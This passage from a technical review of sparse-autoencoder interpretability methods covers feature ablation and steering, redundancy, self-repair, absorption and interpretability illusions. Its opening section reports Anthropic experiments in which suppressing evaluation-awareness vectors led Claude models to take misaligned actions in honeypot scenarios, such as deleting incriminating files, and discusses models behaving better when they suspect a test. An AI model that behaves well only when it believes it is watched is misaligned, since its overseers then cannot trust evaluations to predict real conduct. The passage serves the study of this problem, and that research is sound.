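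Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives the most detailed published numbers. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and looked for features whose activation on test scenarios grew between an early snapshot and the final model. The top ten features on various tests included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The same lists also included features for colons in data files and fragments of words, so Anthropic had to pick the relevant features by their meaning.

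Besides those four features, Anthropic tested six others, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four contrast vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations for two opposite sentences, for example one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real. Anthropic subtracted one of the 14 vectors at a time, at every token, while the model worked through scenarios that gave it an incentive to act unethically.

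| Test | Awareness stated, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | one or a few cases | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test much less often, but the effect on its actions was less consistent. For most vectors, suppression led to misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or in none, and the 8–9% is the highest rate among the 14. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when a contrast vector for testing was suppressed.

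As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features, matched in length to the chosen SAE features. These reduced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 responses. This is good evidence that ordinary damage does not cause such actions at this strength, but weaker evidence about how unusual the chosen vectors are. If one in five random features caused misaligned actions, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 11% of the time. The control was also not matched to the contrast vectors, which varied in length and include the one used in the file-deletion case.

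Anthropic raises several doubts about its own results. It set the steering strengths by trial and error and discarded garbled transcripts, but a milder loss of reasoning could remain. In the file-deletion case, the model acted without its usual deliberation, possibly because the edit had weakened its reasoning. The vectors might carry something about ethics as well as tests, although their labels and source sentences give no sign of that. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It found no sign of a wish to fool evaluators, and it suspects that a test simply makes ethical principles more prominent.

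The result can also be interpreted another way, because negative steering acts even where a feature is inactive. Subtracting the fiction vector may therefore push the model towards treating a scenario as definitely real, beyond removing a suspicion that it is fictional.

The best candidate for a single explanatory feature came from longer audits on 50 prompts, in which another model plays the user over several turns and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the strongest effects in the experiment clearly exceeded those of random features. Post-training had strengthened this feature, among others, and some of the final model's good conduct depends on it. Anthropic could complete the case by adding the feature to the early snapshot and checking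 whether the snapshot's conduct improves. The early snapshot responded more strongly to suppression than the final model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that later training also improved behaviour in ways unrelated to tests.

### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the suppression experiment, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extended it to tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. On Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), and had limited effects elsewhere. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model might help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests, or checking whether a situation is staged might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which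 case it would also check in real use.

As thezvi remarks, it should be possible to find out which explanation is right. One could suppress the features while the model processes records of genuine misuse. If it complies more often there too, the features help it recognise misuse, and calling them "evaluation awareness" is misleading. He also notes that steering reduced what the model wrote about tests but may have done little to reduce its unstated awareness of them, in which case the measured effects would be smaller than the true ones.

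*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) also describes suppression experiments on Claude Mythos. By June 2026, Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's outputs mentioned tests much more often than those of its predecessors. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

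For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also published a score based on the model's internal activations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model rates evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It objects that the system card barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

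The objection is a good one, because the judge assigns a score of 6, which implies a causal finding, by interpreting a transcript and a set of readings. Nobody has removed the awareness in these transcripts to see whether the choice changes. The Sonnet 4.5 card, a year older, reports such a test, with random controls. Repeating it on the 43% of transcripts would show how often the judge's causal explanation is correct.

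### One feature, several vectors or a circuit

| Behaviour | What the claim names | Test of necessity | Test of sufficiency | Did training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour after bad health advice | One feature | Suppression moved the model for many features, with no separate figure for this one | Up 53 points in an aligned model | Not shown for this feature |
| Sycophantic agreement | Two groups of heads and their order | Ablating early heads restored correct answers | Not tested by adding the opinion to a plain run | Early heads' share more than doubled |
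| Good conduct under test | 14 vectors around one idea | Misaligned actions rose from 0 to at most 8–9% | Not tested | Four features grew |

The claim about the provocative feature is the most specific of these in one sense, since it concerns a single direction out of two million. But it doesn't explain what activates the feature in the misaligned model or what later layers do with it. The work on evaluation awareness identifies several vectors, which the researchers grouped according to their idea of what a test looks like. These vectors had quite different effects on behaviour, so the data don't support treating them as a single representation of evaluation awareness. Similarly, 64 features captured only part of the refusal signal in Gemma 2.

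Chen and colleagues make the most detailed claim, even though they study attention heads, which are coarser units than features. They describe where the opinion enters, what form it takes, which later heads use it and what happens when it is absent. Together this describes a circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them, and it leads to predictions that can fail. One prediction did fail, because the same heads should have handled "Are you sure?" if they carried social pressure in general, and mostly they did not. A single feature with a label and a large steering effect leads to fewer such predictions, so a wrong label could go unnoticed for much longer.

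## Why can removing a feature show too little?

Removing a feature can have little or no effect on the output even when the model depends on the concept in the feature's label. Another feature may carry the same concept, later layers may make up for the loss, or part of the concept may lie outside the dictionary.

### Redundant features

In an OR circuit, either of two features is enough to produce the output. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 on the input under study. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Attribution patching would also give each feature an effect of zero, because it uses gradients and the output is flat around a + b = 2.

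Redundancy distorts any ranking built from single ablations. Add a third feature c, also with an activation of 1, that contributes a tenth as much:

m = min(1, a + b) + 0.1c

| Features removed | m | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | – |
| a | 1.1 | 0 |
| b | 1.1 | 0 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| a and b | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A researcher who kept only the top-ranked feature would keep c and discard a and b, which produce nearly all of the output. Repeating the ranking after each removal is also misleading. Once a is removed, b has an effect of 1, so b looks indispensable and a looks irrelevant, although the two are interchangeable.

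Redundancy can also be partial. If a = b = 0.8, removing one feature lowers min(1, a + b) from 1 to 0.8, while removing both lowers it to 0. The joint effect is 1, much larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is 0.4. Such a gap is a warning sign of redundancy. The style and alignment edits in Gemma also showed this gap, though the shape of the loss may have contributed to it.

### Splitting and absorption

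A dictionary can also divide one concept among features that are active on different inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and encoded the activation at the word with public SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. In one of these dictionaries, the letter L had separate features for lowercase and uppercase. Ablating the lowercase feature can't affect a word such as "Louise", so on a test set balanced between lowercase and uppercase words, the ablation would show only about half of the concept's effect.

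Such splits are fairly easy to find. Chanin and colleagues fitted a probe to the best feature for a letter, then to the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split.

Absorption is harder to notice. One dictionary had a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", which had its own feature. A probe had learned a direction for "starts with S", and the "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to it as the main feature's was. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction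 from the feature before ablating it, the effect almost disappeared.

The main S feature is inactive on the word "short", so the measured effect of ablating it there is exactly zero. A researcher couldn't tell this from the feature's label, because the words that activate the feature do begin with S.

Training for sparsity favours this arrangement. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" have length 1 and are at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct the vector with a total activation of 2, while a single feature that points along the sum does so just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. In a simulation with four artificial features, absorption appeared when one feature was active only when another was, but not when all four were independent.

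Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, so a larger dictionary doesn't help. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely off and a single other feature dominates. In a preference-tuned model, a "polite phrasing" feature could be off in apologies if a more specific apology feature represented the politeness there. Ablating "polite phrasing" would then leave every apology as polite as before.

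### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair is a change in later components that offsets an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention and MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the most likely token when later layers stay the same. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

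When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer often added more to the logit than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it had never lost a component in training.

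Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation effect by a constant. In the last MLP, a few neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts, so researchers can't prevent it by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

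Some of the repair comes from the same kind of rescaling that weakens the rest of an activation under strong steering. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the rescaling before the logits divides by a smaller number and makes everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else can respond:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

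Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough guide. Rescaling should matter less for preference metrics, which compare two outputs. If the metric is a logit difference of 1 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the same formula and ratio give a change of −0.49.

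Rushing and Nanda also count erasure as self-repair, which is debatable. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. That was the head's net contribution in the intact model, so the ablation arguably measures its effect correctly. Ablation is misleading when a backup becomes active only after the head is removed, because the small drop then understates how much the intact model relied on the head.

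All this evidence comes from heads and layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also repair the loss of a feature. The closest recent evidence comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Instruction-tuned models had the same pattern. In checkpoints of three OLMo models, it emerged during pretraining, so preference-tuned models probably inherit it.

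When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer added some of it back, mainly in the early layers. The correction also varied by direction. They estimated the next layer's response to one extra unit along each of the strongest directions in a layer's output, and many responses were near −1, which cancels the unit, while others were near 0.5, which reinforces it. Little of a feature along a cancelled direction would remain in the residual stream one layer later, so ablating the feature might change little.

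Patrawala and colleagues intervened on whole layers, so they did not test this prediction about features. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not the pattern, so self-repair can't be the only cause.

### Information that the edit doesn't reach

Ablating a feature doesn't remove the part of the concept that lies in the reconstruction error, and that part may be enough to keep the behaviour unchanged. Suppose an activation contains politeness with strength 1.0, the dictionary assigns 0.6 of it to the politeness feature and leaves the rest in the error, and a later layer promotes polite words whenever the strength exceeds 0.3. After the ablation, the remaining 0.4 is still above that threshold, so the model is as polite as before.

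In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the activation predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs, so the error is not just noise unrelated to the activation. This result suggests that the dictionaries largely miss whole groups of directions, some of which may belong to concepts that a larger SAE would learn.

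Larger dictionaries reduce the linearly predictable part of the error, but in the middle layers of both Gemma models the rest of the error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Both parts of the error affected the model's loss in proportion to their size, so Engels and colleagues give no reason to dismiss either as harmless. In the earlier hybrid of the base and chat versions of Gemma, replacing only the error closed about as much of the gap over full responses as replacing all the features.

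Removing a feature can also show too little if the model has already copied the information to another position. In the first-letter experiments, ablations at the word's token had little effect after layer 17, because attention had already copied the letter to the last token, where the model gives its answer. Editing the feature at every position only partly solves this, because the copied information may activate a different feature at its new position, and a later layer may work out the concept again from the words of the prompt.

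### The Assistant and its personas

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, chose steering over ablation because of these problems. They studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, represents three kinds of speaker: its default Assistant, a persona that the prompt assigns, and a character in a story. The personas were a janitor at a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The dataset had 42,500 prompts. In most of them, a user expressed one of 25 emotions, because the researchers expected emotional conversations to bring out the differences between speakers.

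They encoded activations at layers 9, 17 and 22 with SAEs of about 65,000 features. They looked at the tokens between the user's turn and the response, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that were active often enough and distinguished between the kinds of speaker. At the tokens between turns, features also had to stay active when the prompt was reworded, but the frequency threshold was only 40%, to allow for concepts that the SAE had split across several features.

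Danilov and colleagues give two reasons for not using ablation. If several features carry a concept, ablating one leaves the others intact. The model can also recover the information from another token, where different features represent it. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They give no figures for this check, and how to interpret the result depends on how they linked the feature to the behaviour. If they did so by steering, the feature could be one of several that carry the concept, or the model may not normally use it at all.

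The researchers steered each feature in both directions, by twice its highest observed activation. Adding a feature should produce its behaviour even when other features carry the same concept. Subtracting it can reveal an effect that its label wouldn't suggest. They tested each feature on 12 prompts, with six responses per prompt, and used a language model to describe the changes. The model's judgements of whether a response showed the effect agreed with a person's 92% of the time. A feature passed if it had a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 responses for at least two of the six combinations of speaker type and steering direction.

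That left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers. Many made the text more literary, changed its tone or introduced a subject such as machinery. Fifteen made the model act more like the Assistant. Four of these, all at layer 9, made the model discuss how it would play a role instead of playing it. The other eleven added traits such as offering help, or made a persona describe itself as an AI.

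The personas kept much of the Assistant's feature set. Features for the Assistant's traits were active in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of persona samples on average, but in at most 2.2% of story samples. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona. The speakers shared fewer features deeper in the model, where features for tone and subject matter distinguished the personas.

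Subtracting 11 of the literary features produced Assistant-like text, although most of them were almost never active when the Assistant was speaking. Ablating those features in an ordinary Assistant conversation would have done nothing. Two at layer 9 appeared to mark immersion in a character. The percentages are the share of samples in which each feature was active at least once:

| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Requested story |
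|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4360 | 7.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 133 | 4.3% | 100% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

When Danilov and colleagues added either feature, characters gained depth and mannerisms. Subtracting either one made the model sound like an assistant attempting a role, and the effect was strongest when they subtracted both. Feature 133 was also sometimes active in the default Assistant, mostly when users expressed strong emotions such as stress or anger. Some of those responses were oddly theatrical.

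The main results also held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with separately trained SAEs. One Llama feature was active in all or nearly all persona and story samples and in none of the Assistant samples. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma's immersion feature was active from the first turn, while Llama's reached the level typical of personas by the fourth turn.

Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range of activations. They also steered 50 random directions per layer at similar strengths, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed the same test at the three layers. So a consistent effect on the text is weak evidence that a feature is special. The random directions had less coherent effects, and none brought out the Assistant. This is moderately informative at layer 9, where we would expect about three of the 36 passing directions to bring out the Assistant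 if they did so as often as the real features. At the later layers, the real features do so too rarely for us to expect more than one case among the random directions.

A test with much smaller doses is somewhat reassuring. For the 11 literary features, Danilov and colleagues measured movement along the direction from the Assistant's average activation to the personas' average. Adding a feature generally moved the model towards the personas, and subtracting it moved the model towards the Assistant. These shifts were consistent across prompts, but some were not unusually large compared with those from random SAE features. Even at its best layer, the weakest feature's shift was only one standard deviation beyond the random features' average, and about one random feature in six would shift the model at least that far.

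The study is therefore better evidence about which features the speakers share than about which ones they need. Danilov and colleagues warn against treating the immersion features as necessary, as sufficient or as a complete set.

### What better ablations cost

The two immersion features would be a good test of joint ablation. If removing either one from a persona changes little but removing both brings back the Assistant, they are redundant. If removing both also changes little, the model may not normally rely on them, even though steering with them has an effect, or other features may also maintain the persona.

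Testing every combination of features takes too many runs. With 73 active features at a token, there are 2,628 pairs and 62,196 groups of three. Ablating a large group first, and dividing it only if that has an effect, takes fewer runs. But ablating a large group also removes unrelated content, and a positive result supports a claim only about the group as a whole.

Choosing which features to group is also difficult. Grouping by label would miss absorption, because a feature labelled "short" would not be grouped under "starts with S". Grouping by direction can catch it, but only with a low similarity threshold. Chanin and colleagues required a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the probe's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine would exceed that, so they also required the feature's ablation effect to be clearly larger than any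 other feature's.

Instead of grouping features, a researcher can train a probe to find the concept's direction and remove that whole direction from the activation. This removes what split features, absorbed features and the reconstruction error contribute along that direction. But the probe requires labelled examples, and its direction may include things that merely accompany the concept, such as length in the case of politeness. The experiment also no longer tests the feature that the researcher set out to explain.

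If a removed concept reappears later in the model, researchers have to edit several layers and positions. They need a separate dictionary for each layer and have to search each one for the relevant features. Every additional edit also increases the risk of damaging the model's general abilities.

Self-repair requires a different remedy. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation of heads, holding the normalisation divisor at its original value, or patching only selected paths. Holding all later components fixed would prevent compensation completely, but it would also block any legitimate effect that passes through them. The test would measure only the component's direct effect in the intact model, which can differ greatly from how the model's behaviour would change without it.

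## Why can intervening on a feature show too much?

Intervening on a feature can suggest that a model depends on a concept it doesn't use, usually because the edit changed more than the feature's label implies. Redundancy and self-repair cause the opposite error by hiding a real dependence.

### Overlapping directions

The directions in an SAE's dictionary are not at right angles, so editing one feature also moves the activation along others. Suppose a politeness feature and a list feature have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.4, and later layers read only the list direction. Ablating the politeness feature at an activation of 5 subtracts 5 units along its direction, which lowers the activation's component along the list direction by 5 × 0.4 = 2. If each unit of that component adds 0.05 to the gap in average log-probability, the gap falls by 0.1. In the SimPO example,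 this would raise the loss from 3.05 to 4.02, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model depends on politeness.

This could happen in two ways. If the model stores the two concepts in overlapping directions, polite text slightly raises the list reading, so the dependence is real but accidental. If politeness and lists often occurred together in the SAE's training data, the SAE may instead have learned a "politeness" direction that is partly about lists. Ablating that direction then removes information about lists, and the researcher credits the effect to the wrong concept.

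To check for overlap, a researcher can subtract only the part of the politeness direction that is at a right angle to the list direction. If the effect disappears, the overlap was responsible. But it is hard to know which of tens of thousands of neighbours to check. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 65,000 random directions to a given direction would reach only about 0.09. A similarity of 0.4 therefore suggests that the concepts are related, like politeness and apology, and related concepts are the ones a researcher most wants to tell apart.

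### Activations the model never produces

Even an edit along a well-chosen direction can create a combination of values that no text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that, for almost any region except a box aligned with the coordinate axes, patching enough pairs this way eventually produces a point outside the region.

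They also found such divergence with three common methods in language models. One test replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, so it measured the effect of dropping the reconstruction error rather than of editing a feature.

Unusual activations are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units, which classifies an input as A if any unit is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit, natural B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to a B input makes the network classify it as A, as intended, but for one of the two B inputs only the third unit is active.

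To confirm the diagnosis, they move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, and the answer A disappears. This check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify even that midpoint as A. The check also removes the answer for the other B input, where the edit had worked through the first unit, which natural A inputs do use. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, so mean ablation also calls for caution.

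An edit can also appear to work on the test prompts but cause problems on others. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context can switch the answer to a third class, C. According to the network's formulas, natural A inputs switch only when the signal exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25, but one of the edited inputs switches at 0.75. Tests that use only signals weaker than 0.75 would miss this change.

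Grant and colleagues train directions with a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. On simulated data, this cut their measure of the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. SAE directions are already fixed, so a researcher can control only the replacement value and the dose. Patching in a value that the feature takes on similar text is safer than multiplying its activation by 15, the largest multiplier they report from earlier experiments.

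### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case where the choice of direction makes the result of patching misleading. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces only the component of an activation along one direction with the same component from the donor input. This changes the answer only if the component differs between the two inputs and later layers respond to it. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts, a "disconnected" part that varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" part that would affect the output but never varies.

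Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit (disconnected) | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit (dormant) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
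| Equal mix of first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching the mix of the first and second units works as well as patching the third unit, although the unpatched network never uses the second unit. The patch moves the first two units together, so variation in the first also changes the second.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task, indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. The first measure below is the average percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

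| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer, yet patching one direction inside it removes nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on the MLP's output, is removed. Many directions can have such a part, because at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected from its output. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same kind of removal, which suggests that the model uses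 it.

### The reply to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information across units. They argue that even the third unit of the copying network would count as an illusion under the test. Part of that unit's direction is also disconnected, and they calculate that patching only the connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, rather than to 5.

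That calculation mistakenly leaves the connected part at a length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With the right length, the output is exactly 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the illusory mix. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the connected part of any direction lies along it. The network is too simple to show whether the test works, but the GPT-2 result doesn't rely on it.

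Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They interpret the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also object to measuring shares of a logit difference, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of the difference. The change here was much larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components often share one signal.

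In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. In Wu and colleagues' own search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 switched the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, while patching the MLP did so in 4%. Even a high score needs care because, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out, it assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not hold in real networks.

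SAE features should be less prone to the illusion, because SAE training doesn't search for directions that change the output. Makelov and colleagues also consider residual-stream directions safer than those inside an MLP. But picking the features with the largest effects from 65,000 candidates is also a search, so those effects need to be checked on new inputs. The FSRL adapter is more prone to the illusion, because it was trained to make edits that lower the preference loss. Those edits may combine features in ways that ordinary text never does, which would be consistent with the adapter's garbled output.

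### What activates a feature and what it does

Even when an intervention has a real effect, the feature's label can describe the wrong thing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score is how much more likely the model becomes to produce one of the 20 when they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

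A feature at layer 8 of one model had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on forms of the word "primary", but an output score of only 0.000005. A moderate dose had no visible effect on the topic of the model's output, and a high dose made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and the right dose made the model write coherent text about hair.

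Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of each model, input scores were usually high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Layer 12, where the FSRL adapter makes its edits, is in the first half of both Gemma models, so its feature labels may be more accurate about what the features detect than about what they cause the model to write.

Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the average number of promoted tokens per generated text. This test partly repeats the selection, because the output score uses the same list of tokens. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test because a language model grades the text for the concept, fluency and instruction-following. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores published with AxBench. The gain was smaller in their own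 reruns, where filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times). The filter also seems to drop a concept along with its feature, so the filtered and unfiltered averages may cover different concepts.

Choosing features by output score is better suited to steering a model than to finding what the model depends on. The score uses an intervention ten times as large as the strongest activation on the prompt, so it may reflect effects that never occur in ordinary use. A feature that works through several later layers, as a politeness feature easily could, may also score low because it promotes no fixed list of words.

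### Choosing by correlation or by effect

Many studies select features by how closely their activations track a behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that this evidence generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose politeness and length have equal values in every response. A model that scores only politeness and a model that scores only length would then produce identical data. Ablating politeness would affect only the first model, but no statistic computed from those responses could show which of the two a researcher has.

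They also work out why a prediction from correlation goes wrong. The prediction comes from a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the feature's activation. Its slope times the average size of the edit gives the predicted change. The true effect, for a small edit, comes from the model's gradient. The difference has three parts:

predicted change − true effect = curvature + omitted variable − covariance

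| Part | Where the error comes from | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | The slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt | The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the feature passes 2. Prompts at 0 and 4 give a slope of 0.25, but the slope at each is 0 |
| Omitted variable | The probe credits the feature with the effect of something that varies with it | Only length affects the output, but politeness rises with it. The probe gives politeness a slope of 1, and editing politeness does nothing |
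| Covariance | The edit is larger where the model is more sensitive | The feature is 4 on a tenth of prompts, where the slope is 1. Elsewhere both are 0. Multiplying the averages gives −0.04 for an ablation, but the true average effect is −0.4 |

For steering with a fixed dose, the covariance is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the gradient-based effect of steering was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's prediction, so correlation overstated these effects. The probe also got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for the gradient. But a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probe read only the last token, where many of the features were inactive, so the low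 score doesn't mean that the probe usually predicted the wrong direction.

Selecting features by gradient also led to larger ablation effects on new prompts than selecting them by correlation, in every combination of model and task. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the highest statistical scores was not the best way to choose features for steering. Features with directions similar to a probe's direction steered about as well, so when a concept is split across several features, a list of top scores can leave out useful ones.

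### One feature in many contexts

A large average effect doesn't show that a feature does the same thing in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how consistent features' effects are at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded the change in every token's logit, and compared the directions of these changes. If ablating a feature mainly lowers the logit of "France" in one context and mainly raises the logit of "Japan" in another, the two changes have a cosine similarity near zero.

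They studied two groups of features. Pointer-like features were active throughout tasks that require an operation on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that followed it. Value-like features came from a test of which country a city is in.

| Features | Examined | One consistent direction | Other simple structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
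| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
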